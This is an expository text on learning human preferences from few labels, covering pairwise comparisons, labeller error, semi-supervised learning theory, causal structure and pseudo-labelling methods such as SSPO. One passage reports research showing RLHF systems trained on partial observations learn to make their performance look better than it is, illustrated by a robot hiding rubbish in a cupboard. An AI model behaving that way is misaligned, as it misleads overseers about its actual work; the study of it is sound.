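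Comparisons between two options can also fail to reveal groups of people with different preferences. Suppose half of a platform's users rank three kinds of video in the order news, sport, comedy, and the other half rank them in reverse. If each user compares one pair, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a general result of this kind and concludes that people would have to rank at least three options for a learner to identify the groups.

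The assumption that each option has a single score does help, though, because each comparison then improves the estimate for every other comparison involving the same option. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this with learning every pair separately, in a simple example where the single score is correct. With K options, the paper's upper limit on the error is about √K times larger when the learner treats each pair separately, or roughly ten times larger for a hundred options. If people's preferences are circular, a single score can't represent them, however many comparisons the learner uses.

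### What is the labeller comparing?

Researchers can misread even an honest and careful comparison. When someone compares two short recordings of an agent's behaviour, researchers usually assume that the person prefers the one with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest that people may instead prefer the one with the lower regret, meaning the one in which the agent gave up less value by acting badly.

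They illustrate the difference with two recordings of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the recording ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape against the wall. The scrape is penalised, so the first recording has the higher total reward. Most people would probably prefer the second, which has the lower regret because the driver took the best action available.

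Knox and colleagues prove that the interpretation affects what a learner can infer even from unlimited data. If people compare recordings by regret, the ones they rank highest are exactly those in which the agent acts optimally. These recordings show which actions are best in every situation, so the learner can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

This doesn't always work if people compare by total reward. Suppose someone can either get nothing for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10 points. But a labeller who compares total rewards without error will give the same labels whether the prize is 9 or 11, because she will prefer winning to getting nothing and getting nothing to losing. A labeller who compares by regret judges the decision rather than its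 outcome. She will prefer taking the gamble if the prize is 11, even when it loses, and refusing it if the prize is 9.

Another failure occurs in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If the agent loses one point per step, its best plan is to get there quickly. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of two equally long recordings by the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change. But the agent now gains one point per step, so its best plan is to never reach the goal.

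The researchers then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. On preferences kept out of the fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. This is a modest improvement, since the regret model typically gave people's actual preferences a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for total reward and 50 per cent for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to nearly optimal policies. The regret model's advantage was clearest with few preferences.

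They had taught the players what every event in the game was worth in dollars, so they knew the right answers and could sensibly remove anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. Nobody has right answers for checking the viewer's judgements of her evenings. If she says that Tuesday was better than Wednesday, she may mean that she enjoyed the videos more or that she went to bed at a better time, and the learner has to assume one or the other.

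### When labellers are wrong

Labellers sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time, but one press in ten accidentally records the opposite choice. A would then win 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68 per cent of comparisons. The learner would estimate the gap between the scores as about 0.77 instead of 1, but would still rank A above B. Such accidents can reverse the ranking only if they affect more than half the presses.

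*Beyond Binary Preferences* treats some errors as inevitable, since even experienced human moderators disagree substantially about the same content. It cites theoretical work by Im and Li (2025) showing that a model can learn well despite moderate noise if the data is well structured. Some inconsistency can even be useful. In the gamble described by Knox and colleagues, if a labeller occasionally chose the worse result, how often she did so would reveal something about the size of the prize.

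Errors that labellers share don't average out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's labels and then train a system to score highly on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the labellers see only part of what happened, then under certain conditions the resulting system will make its performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both.

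If labellers judged a cleaning robot by photographs of the living room, a robot that pushed the rubbish into a cupboard would score as well as one that took it outside. More labellers wouldn't help if they all saw the same photographs. A learner given information about what the photographs leave out could correct for it, and Lang and colleagues show that this correction is sometimes enough to recover how much people value each course of events, up to an additive constant. In other realistic cases the ambiguity remains. For example, if a full cupboard and an empty one always produce the same photograph and leave labellers with the same beliefs, their choices can't reveal how much they mind the rubbish.

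A labeller may also have no settled preference to report. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on human feedback, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks the reader which is better. A reader who picks one may not have preferred either until asked to choose. Lambert notes that how a screen displays the options influences which one people prefer, and that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although the usual methods treat the labels as independent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that people construct some of their preferences, and challenges the assumption that a reward function can represent them.

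Calling such answers errors would be misleading, because the person may have had no earlier preference to misreport. A researcher can check how stable the answers are by asking again with the options in a different order. If the viewer keeps saying that she would rather have slept, even when the researcher rewords the question, her answer is better evidence than one that changes with the wording, though she could be consistently mistaken.

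## When do a few labels suffice, and when does unlabelled data help?

The late-night viewer might answer a question about her evenings every morning for a week or two, but she won't do it for years, whereas her log covers every evening. A semi-supervised learner would use the log to group the evenings and her few answers to label the groups. Researchers have learned a good deal about when this works, mostly from tasks much simpler than preferences.

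### The cluster assumption

Unlabelled data shows which inputs are common and which are rare, but the learner needs to estimate the probability of each label given the input. Better knowledge of how common different inputs are can improve an estimate of that probability only if the two are linked, as von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*.

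The most familiar link is the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs in the same cluster, or natural group, have the same label. For the viewer, it would mean that if two evenings look alike in her log, she wanted both or neither. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory and find that most other assumptions are variations on this one. For example, low-density separation puts the boundary between two labels where there are few examples. The manifold assumption measures closeness along the paths that the data follow, as one might measure the distance between houses on opposite banks of a river by road rather than straight across the water.

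The multi-view assumption holds that the input has two parts, each of which is enough to determine the label. The viewer's log and her sleep tracker's readings might be two such parts, and a learner could then use each to correct the mistakes it makes when using the other.

### How many labels does it take to name the groups?

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, studied the most favourable case, in which unlimited unlabelled data has already revealed two groups and the learner only has to find out which is which. Without labels, it can only guess, and is wrong half the time. With more labels, its error falls exponentially towards the lowest that any rule could achieve.

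Suppose the viewer's evenings fall into two groups. On some she picks a film and watches it to the end, and on others she flicks from clip to clip. She wanted 90 per cent of the evenings in one group and only 10 per cent of those in the other, but the learner doesn't know which group is which. It asks her about a few evenings chosen at random, and she answers truthfully. Each answer points to the right naming with a probability of 90 per cent, and the learner goes with the majority. With n answers, where n is odd, the chance that the majority is wrong is

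P(wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are misleading.

| Answers | Chance of naming the groups wrongly | Evenings misjudged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 10.2% |

The last column can't fall below 10 per cent, because a tenth of the evenings in each group are exceptions. Every two further answers cut the chance of naming the groups wrongly to about a third of what it was, so answers beyond the fifth help little.

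The first answer makes the biggest difference because the log fits both namings equally well, just as it does an explanation and its double negative. Even one fairly reliable answer makes one naming more likely than the other.

The learner needs more labels when there are more groups. With a hundred groups, each of which could be wanted or unwanted independently of the others, it would need about 13 answers per group, or 1,300 in all, for a 99 per cent chance of naming every group correctly. That is a lot to ask of one person, but a platform could easily collect that many answers from millions of users, if the groups mean the same thing to all of them.

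The reliability of the answers matters more. If each answer were right only 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five would be wrong 32 per cent of the time, and reducing this to below 1 per cent would take about 130 answers. If the answers were right less than half the time, asking more questions would make the learner more confident in the wrong naming. The calculation assumes her mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if she gives all five answers in the same remorseful mood.

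### How much can unlabelled data save?

Castelli and Cover's result assumes that the groups correspond to the labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) asked how much unlabelled data helps without assuming anything about how the labels are distributed. To give unlabelled data the best chance of helping, they let the learner know exactly how common every input is, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data.

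Suppose the viewer is happy with any evening of videos up to a certain length and unhappy with anything longer. The learner has to find the cut-off. The log records how often she watches for one hour or for three, but those frequencies fit any cut-off. For simple rules like this, and inputs spread smoothly along a line, Ben-David and colleagues prove that even knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed can't reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that a similar limit holds for every kind of rule.

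According to Mey and Loog, later work partly confirmed this conjecture. If the family of possible rules has limited flexibility, the saving is limited too, although the limit can be large for more flexible families. The conjecture fails for some families of unlimited flexibility. Suppose all the data lie on a closed loop that can have any shape, with one label on one half and another on the other half. Once the learner knows the loop's shape from unlabelled data, it only has to find the two places where the label changes. A learner that has only labelled examples can't learn the rule, because a sufficiently twisted loop would fit whatever labels it had seen.

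The saving disappears if any assignment of labels to inputs is possible. Mey and Loog report a proof for a finite set of inputs: a learner without unlabelled data needs no more labels than a learner with it, provided the first is allowed about twice the error and twice the chance of failure. If the viewer's wants could divide her evenings in any way, we could infer nothing about the hundredth evening from her answers about the other 99, however similar the evenings were.

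Unlabelled data can still be useful in practice despite these limits, because people usually assume something about the labels when they use it. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) shows that it helps significantly in large classes of problems when the amount of data is limited. But the paper adds that if the groups are at all separate, enough labelled examples will reveal them without the unlabelled data. Unlabelled data is therefore most useful when there is enough of it to reveal the groups but too few labels to do so, as is usually the case with preferences.

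### When the groups do not match what she wants

Suppose the log still divides the viewer's evenings into films and clips, but she is glad of either when she can sleep late the next day and regrets either before an early shift. If half the evenings in each group come before an early shift, the learner will misjudge half of her evenings however it uses the majority of five answers to label the groups as wanted or regretted. It could have learned the right rule from a few labels by ignoring the groups and comparing her answers with her work rota.

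Unlabelled data can mislead a learner even when the groups match the labels. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with one tightly bunched group and one that is more spread out. The evenings the viewer enjoys might all last about an hour, for instance, while the ones she regrets last anything from one hour to five. The emptiest stretch between the two groups is too far towards the long evenings, so a learner that puts its boundary there counts too many regretted evenings as enjoyed. In their example, it makes about a quarter more mistakes than it would with the best boundary, and in a more extreme case about twice as many. In another of their examples, the groups overlap so much that they form a single hump, and the best boundary runs through its peak, where the data is densest.

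Ben-David and colleagues object that assumptions linking labels to groups are hard to verify. Labels can provide a rough check, though unlabelled data can't verify them. If the learner asked about ten evenings from a group in which 90 per cent were wanted, her answers would split six to four or more evenly only about one time in 80. If half the group's evenings were wanted and half regretted, they would split that evenly about two times in three. It is therefore worth collecting a few more labels than naming the groups requires, to test the groups as well.

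No general precaution makes unlabelled data safe to use. Mey and Loog describe a result showing that, for a common type of model and under mild conditions, there is always some set of true labels for which adding the unlabelled data makes the predictions worse. A designer can't rule out such labels and can only judge that they are unlikely.

### Does the label cause the data, or the data the label?

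Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that we can predict when unlabelled data will help by asking whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

When someone decides to write a 7, the decision causes the marks on the paper. A handwriting recognition program works backwards, from the marks to the intended digit. Sevens tend to look alike because they have the same kind of cause, so a large set of unlabelled digits contains groups that correspond to the labels. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and expect that unlabelled data may help with it.

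Prediction in the causal direction means predicting an effect from its cause, such as predicting whether people will fall ill from whether they smoke. A survey of how many people smoke doesn't show how dangerous smoking is. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that how a cause produces its effect is independent of how common the cause is, so information about one gives no information about the other. Under this assumption, extra unlabelled inputs can't improve the estimate of how the label depends on the input, so Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning pointless in this case.

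They checked the idea against experiments that other researchers had published. Among 26 classification datasets, unlabelled data didn't significantly reduce errors in the three they considered causal, but it did in several that they considered anticausal or confounded (a confounded dataset is one where the input and the label share a hidden cause). When the task was to predict a number, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones. These results support their hypothesis, but there were few causal datasets, and they had to decide for themselves which datasets were causal.

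Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, later proved a version of this for one simple model where the learner fills in the gaps in a steadily rising curve. In that model, unlabelled data helps if and only if a precise form of the independence assumption fails, and they expect it to fail only in the anticausal direction.

Unlabelled data may still help in the causal direction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that knowing which inputs are common can reduce a learner's average error, because the learner can concentrate on getting the common cases right. This knowledge doesn't by itself make any particular prediction more accurate.

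### Preferences cause behaviour, but so do biases

Preferences cause behaviour, so inferring them from a log seems to be anticausal prediction, where unlabelled data may help. How likely it is to help depends partly on what the label records. If the viewer says whether she wanted to watch last night, she is reporting something that influenced what she did. Her tiredness this morning, however, is an effect of her watching, so predicting it from the log runs in the causal direction, and more evenings of unlabelled data should help less.

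The larger difficulty is that biases also cause behaviour. A viewer may behave similarly on different evenings because she wanted the same thing or because she was subject to the same bias. For example, the app might sometimes start the next clip automatically, which keeps her watching whether she wants to or not.

| | She wants to watch | She would rather sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Next clip starts automatically | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
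| She has to start each clip | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |

A learner that sorts evenings by length will find two obvious groups, one around 100 minutes and the other around 25, which reflect how the app was set. If she wants to watch on half the evenings in each row, giving each group a single label will misclassify half of her evenings. But if the learner compares only evenings with the same setting, the 120-minute evenings separate from the 90-minute ones and the 40-minute evenings from the 10-minute ones. A few labels are then enough to name these groups.

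Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same correction for predicting a disease from its risk factors and symptoms, where the risk factors may also affect the symptoms directly. They propose a conditional cluster assumption, that cases share a label if they belong to the same group after the learner accounts for the causes. In one of their illustrations, standard methods group the cases by their causes and mislabel almost half of them.

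They tested several methods on artificial data and on two medical datasets, with 10 or 20 labelled cases and 200 unlabelled ones. Only one method, which was based on the conditional assumption, beat ordinary supervised learning on all five datasets. For heart disease, it raised accuracy from 53 to 72 per cent, although a standard semi-supervised method that ignored the causal structure did slightly better, at 75 per cent. Other methods that relied on more detailed assumptions about the data did worse on heart disease than the same model trained on labels alone. The researchers suggest that those assumptions were wrong.

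They assume that somebody already knows which features are causes and which are effects. For heart disease, a doctor can supply this. For the viewer, somebody has to make the normative assumption that automatic playback changes what she does without changing what she wants. That seems safe enough for automatic playback, but it is less obvious for wine or loneliness. These may weaken her resolve, but they may also give her a good reason to want company from a screen. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to data with more complicated relationships between causes and effects. Its method learns a model of how the data arises, with the help of unlabelled examples, and then uses the model to generate artificial labelled examples for training.

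The correction also works only if the log records the relevant causes. If the app didn't record its playback setting, the learner could not make the comparison. And if she watched for 90 minutes with automatic playback whether she wanted to or not, the evenings she wanted to watch would look identical to those she didn't, so no grouping could separate them. The learner would need more information, such as what she did the next day, or a label for each evening.

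Two views of the same evening don't necessarily solve this either. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the theory behind the multi-view approach relies on the two views being independent once the label is known, as we would expect if the label were their only common cause. Automatic playback lengthens the viewer's log and shortens the sleep her tracker records. Both views would therefore reflect the app's setting, and a learner could mistake their agreement for evidence of what she wanted.

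Some behaviour is nearly as good as a label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider an effect that is a noisy copy of the label, so unlabelled data contains much the same information as labelled data. If the viewer saved a film to watch again only when she had really wanted to see it, thousands of unlabelled evenings would be very informative about what she wanted. Someone would still have to decide that saving a film reflects what she wanted and that watching the next clip does not.

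### Finding hidden factors without labels

A similar problem arises with images. A photograph of a chair depends on separate factors, such as the chair's colour, its size and the direction of the light, and researchers would like a computer to discover these factors from unlabelled photographs. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

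The basic difficulty appears with just two factors. Suppose that on each evening the viewer wants to watch by an amount w and is tired by an amount t. Both vary independently from evening to evening, following bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her log contains two measurements, a and b, which mix these factors:

a = (w + t) / √2 and b = (w − t) / √2.

The quantities a and b also vary independently and follow the same bell curves. A learner looking for two independent factors behind the log could therefore return w and t, a and b, or any other rotation of the pair. Each choice fits the distribution of the data exactly, so data from more evenings won't help the learner choose between them.

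A few labels are enough for this version of the problem, because what she wants is a weighted sum of the two measurements and only the weights are unknown. If she could state w exactly for two evenings with different mixtures of a and b, the learner could solve for the weights and then calculate w for every other evening in the log. If her answers were less exact, the learner would need more of them.

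Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on images and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels. Their 2020 follow-up found that labelling at most half a per cent of the images was enough to identify good models, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. This is encouraging for semi-supervised learning in general, but the images came mostly from artificial collections designed so that the factors varied independently, which a person's wants and biases don't do. The viewer may be most tempted by her phone when she is tired, and being tired may also change what she wants.

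### Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* describes an optimistic scenario, in which a few judgements are enough to separate preferences from beliefs and biases, and a pessimistic one, in which even extensive examples are not enough. The theory of semi-supervised learning gives a rough idea of how much the two scenarios differ.

Suppose ten circumstances, such as being tired or having been drinking, affect how long the viewer watches, and each is present or absent. In an optimistic case, each circumstance adds or subtracts a fixed number of minutes, and so does wanting to watch. With a long enough log, the learner can estimate the effect of every circumstance and subtract it. The adjusted watch times then fall into two groups, one for evenings when she wanted to watch and one for evenings when she didn't, and about five answers are enough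 to show which is which.

In a pessimistic case, the circumstances interact. Wanting to watch makes her evenings longer when she is tired, shorter when she is tired and has been drinking, and longer again if she also has the next day off. Ten circumstances have 1,024 combinations. If each combination has its own pair of groups to name, five answers for each would take 5,120 questions, or about 14 years at one every morning. Collecting answers from many people would help only if the circumstances interacted in the same way for all of them. In some combinations the two groups may even look identical, which would be worse still.

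Armstrong does not know which scenario we are in. He mentions an informal argument that if a machine could easily work out either human preferences or the human theory of mind, it could easily work out the other. By this argument, evidence about one also bears on the other, which makes the question easier to investigate. For example, if a system could recognise biases in unfamiliar situations after seeing only a few labelled examples, that would be a reason to expect it to learn preferences from few labels too. Language models are an obvious place to look for such evidence.

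The answer may also vary with the kind of preference, and the number of labels a system needs also depends on its task.

| Labels needed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system only has to predict or imitate behaviour | Predicting whether the viewer will start another clip |
| A few | Behaviour falls into a few groups that match what people want, perhaps after correcting for known biases | Five answers show whether she prefers her film evenings or her clip evenings |
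| Many | Wants cut across the groups, or the meaning of the same behaviour changes with each combination of circumstances | She has to answer separately for each combination of tiredness, drink and days off |
| No number is enough without a further assumption | The labels share an error, or the system has to act in situations unlike any that people have labelled | Out of embarrassment, she always says that she would rather have slept |

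## How do semi-supervised preference-learning methods work, and how well?

Researchers have combined a few labels with a lot of unlabelled data in two ways. Some label a person's goals in certain tasks and use those labels to learn what errors she makes. Others ask people to label outcomes, usually by comparing two of them, and train a learner to extend those judgements to outcomes nobody has labelled.

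### Learning a person's errors from known goals

The jars of coins were a small example of labelling goals. We knew the late-night viewer's goal in that task, so we could see how reliably they chose. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) takes a similar approach, with a neural network in place of the single number b. The labelled data is behaviour in tasks where the learner knows the reward function, and the unlabelled data is behaviour in similar tasks where the learner doesn't.

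They wanted a learner that didn't need a list of possible errors in advance. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be no better. If the learner assumes she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on this could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

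Shah and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they add assumptions. All versions of their method assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always aims for the opposite of what she wants also plans the same way in similar tasks. One version therefore also uses some tasks with known rewards, and another assumes that the person is close to optimal.

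For tasks with known rewards, the researchers give the network each task and its rewards, and adjust the network until it produces what the person did. The network then models how she plans, including her errors. For a task with unknown rewards, they keep the network fixed and adjust a guess at the rewards until the network, given that guess, produces the behaviour they observed.

When no rewards are known, the method first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on thousands of simulated tasks. It then uses the network to infer rewards as if the person were perfect, and adjusts both the network and the rewards to fit her behaviour more closely. Because the search starts from a competent planner, it is expected to end at an explanation in which she is nearly competent.

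They tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one giving in to temptation like Alice at the donut shop and the other taking a detour like Beth. Another saw only nearby rewards, one was too confident that each move would go as intended, and one was not confident enough. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. To score a learner, the researchers computed the best plan for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward that plan earned.

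| How the learner models the person | Average of all twelve | Perfect planner | Noisy version of Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 67% | 87% | 53% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Learns her errors from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 99% |
| Starts from near-optimality, with no known rewards | 85–86% | 86–89% | 76–83% |

The last row gives ranges because the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards either together or in turn. On average, learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong errors.

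The network itself lowered scores, however, because it only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact calculation that assumed optimality, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98 per cent. They concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning a person's errors. This held for the simulated people without noise, for whom the calculation scored at least 87 per cent even when it ignored their biases. But it scored only 9 per cent for the noisily rational person and 72 per cent on average, well below the 90 per cent for learning from known rewards. So the conclusion depends on how noisy people are, and it may no longer hold with better networks.

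The methods worked only when they started from near-optimality. Without that start, the inferred rewards earned between −4 and 3 per cent of what was available. Yet one of these failed versions was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the same method with the near-optimal start. Theorem 1 would lead us to expect this, since a learner can fit behaviour very well with a planner and a reward function that are both wrong.

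These experiments don't show that a few labels are enough. In the test of learning from known rewards, 7,000 of the 8,000 behaviours were labelled with their rewards. The people were all simulated, and Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that someone plans in the same way across tasks. It may not hold for the viewer, who may be good at choosing jars but bad at stopping clips.

Later researchers have continued this work with other assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues also rely on known rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* replaces the fixed planner with a person who gradually learns to act well, so it makes an assumption about how her errors change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for every reward that could explain the demonstrations when no demonstrator is optimal.

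### From labelled clips to pseudo-labels

Labelling outcomes has been more common in practice, partly because people can compare two results without anyone knowing their reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent and asked which they preferred. They trained a reward model on the answers and used its scores to train the agent. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

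*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also used the unjudged clips to train the reward model itself. When the reward model predicted with high confidence which of two clips a person would prefer, *SURF* added that prediction, called a pseudo-label, to the training data as if a person had made it. Pseudo-labels take almost no effort to produce, but they contain only the reward model's own predictions, so they help only if those predictions are mostly right.

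### How SSPO works

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies pseudo-labels to language models with a method called SSPO. The labelled data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which answer was preferred. The unlabelled data consists of single answers to other questions, which were collected as examples for language models to imitate and had not been compared with alternatives.

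SSPO scores an answer by the probability the language model assigns to it, averaged over the words and parts of words in the answer, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. Training on the labelled pairs raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

1. Take the scores of the preferred answers in the labelled pairs and estimate how they are distributed, by placing a small bell curve on each score and adding the curves together. Do the same for the rejected answers.
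2. Find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers.
3. Give each unpaired answer the pseudo-label "preferred" if its score is above the threshold and "rejected" if it is below.
4. Train the language model on both the labelled pairs and the pseudo-labelled answers, then repeat with the new scores.

For a threshold δ, the share of misclassified answers is

P(preferred) × P(score below δ, if preferred) + P(rejected) × P(score above δ, if rejected).

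Suppose half the answers are preferred and half are rejected, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If preferred answers average 2 and rejected answers average 0, the best threshold is 1, which misclassifies 16 per cent of answers. If the averages are only 0.5 apart, the best threshold misclassifies 40 per cent, so the pseudo-labels are not much better than random guesses.

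Lee and colleagues can't tell from the unpaired answers how many are good, so they assume that half are. The method tolerates some error in this assumption. With the language model Mistral 7B and 6,113 labelled pairs, the method's main test score fell from 30.0 to about 25.6 when they assumed 10 or 90 per cent instead.

Since early pseudo-labels are unreliable, training relies at first on the labelled pairs alone. The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is

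γ × (loss on labelled pairs) + (1 − γ) × (loss on pseudo-labelled answers).

The weight γ starts at 1 and falls exponentially, but never below the labelled share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, that minimum is about 0.03, so pseudo-labels can eventually receive up to 97 per cent of the weight. The threshold also changes gradually, because each update combines 95 per cent of the old threshold with 5 per cent of the newly calculated one.

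Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some threshold very probably separates all the preferred answers in the labelled pairs from all the rejected ones. The conditions are demanding. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold must lie a distance t from each average, where, for 611 pairs and a probability of 95 per cent,

611 × (e^(−t²/2) + e^(−t²/2)) ≤ 0.05.

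This gives t ≈ 4.5, so the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem therefore assumes the model already separates good answers from bad ones almost perfectly. In the researchers' training run on business questions, the two distributions overlapped substantially at first and separated later. The theorem also covers only the labelled answers, so it doesn't guarantee that the pseudo-labels match people's preferences.

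### How much did the unlabelled answers help?

Lee and colleagues took their comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of compared answers, and their unpaired answers from UltraChat, another public collection. They trained small open language models from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger language model, prefers a model's answers in comparisons. They report both the raw win rate and one corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

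With Mistral 7B and 1 per cent of UltraFeedback (611 comparisons), SSPO achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.7 per cent. The best competing method scored 19.1 per cent with 10 per cent of UltraFeedback (6,113 comparisons). Lee and colleagues cite estimates that an expert comparison can cost $10 to $30. At those prices, the smaller set would cost about $6,000 to $18,000 and the larger about $61,000 to $183,000.

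SSPO's advantage is less clear in other comparisons. With 1 per cent of the labels, its raw win rate was 18.1 per cent, slightly below the 18.7 per cent that the same competitor reached with 10 per cent of the labels. With another language model, Llama 3 8B, SSPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for a competitor with ten times as many labels.

Most of these competing methods did not use the unpaired answers, so Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler way of using them. They trained Mistral on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons, while also training it to imitate every unpaired answer, good or bad.

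| Training, with 611 labelled pairs | Use of the unpaired answers | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 17.0% |
| DPO with imitation | imitates all of them | 26.5% |
| SSPO | sorts them with pseudo-labels | 26.7% |

Almost all the improvement came from imitation, and sorting the answers added 0.2 points. On the raw win rate, sorting added about one point. The unpaired answers seem to have helped mainly as examples of good writing. For example, when asked how to sew a button on a shirt, the SSPO model gave a list of supplies followed by numbered steps, a layout similar to that of a thorough UltraChat answer to nearly the same question.

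People normally assemble such collections from answers they consider worth imitating, so imitating every answer also relies on their judgement. In that sense the data was never entirely unlabelled. If the pool had been a random sample of internet text, sorting it might have mattered much more, and imitating all of it would probably have done harm.

The unpaired answers replaced some of the labels, but adding more labels still helped. SSPO's length-corrected win rate with Mistral rose to 30.0 per cent with 6,113 pairs and to 32.4 per cent with 61,135.

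### How a wrong first guess confirms itself

Suppose a learner has records of 400 of the viewer's evenings, 100 of each kind in the table below. As before, her preference depends on whether she has an early shift the next day. The learner asks her about four of the evenings. She was glad of two, which happen to be film evenings before days off, and regretted the other two, which happen to be clip evenings before early shifts.

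The films or the days off could explain her answers equally well. Suppose the learner gives an evening 3 points for a film and 1 point for a day off, and counts any evening with more than 2 points as one she wants.

| Evening | Score | Pseudo-label | What she would have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film before a day off | 4 | wanted | wanted |
| Film before an early shift | 3 | wanted | regretted |
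| Clips before a day off | 1 | regretted | wanted |
| Clips before an early shift | 0 | regretted | regretted |

The learner now trains on its 400 pseudo-labels. In this data, whether she watched a film predicts the label every time, while whether she had the next day off predicts it only half the time, no better than chance. The learner therefore drops the day off from its rule. It still misjudges 200 evenings, but is now more confident about them. It also no longer ranks a film before a day off above a film before an early shift, which was the part of its first guess that was right.

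Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels wouldn't solve this. If the learner kept only the evenings that scored 4 or 0, it would have 200 examples in which films and days off always coincide, just as they did in her four answers. Starting with the labelled data wouldn't help either, since the film rule fits all four labels. But if the learner asked her about one film evening before an early shift, her answer would contradict the film rule.

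Researchers call this problem confirmation bias. Lee and colleagues point out that if pseudo-labels were nearly random, their effects on training would partly cancel out. The learner's mistakes about the viewer don't cancel out, because they all favour films.

One of Lee and colleagues' simpler experiments suggests how much a model's initial biases can matter. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, lists of ten random words and defined the shortest word as preferred to the longest. With only ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO reached an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the best competitor. When they reversed half of the labels, so that the labels no longer indicated which word was preferred, SSPO was still right 76 per cent of the time with ten pairs, but only 56 per cent with a hundred.

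Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise. But if the labels were uninformative, something else must have led the model to the right answer, perhaps a tendency in GPT-2 to score short words higher. If the model had started with the opposite tendency, training on its own pseudo-labels might have reinforced that instead.

### PerSPL: different pseudo-labels for different people

SSPO trains one model for everybody, so it has a single threshold for what counts as a good answer. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns each person's preferences separately. It uses a small set of labelled comparisons from each person and a large pool of unlabelled answers that everyone shares. If one person likes brief answers and another likes detailed ones, the method can pseudo-label the same long answer "rejected" for the first person and "preferred" for the second.

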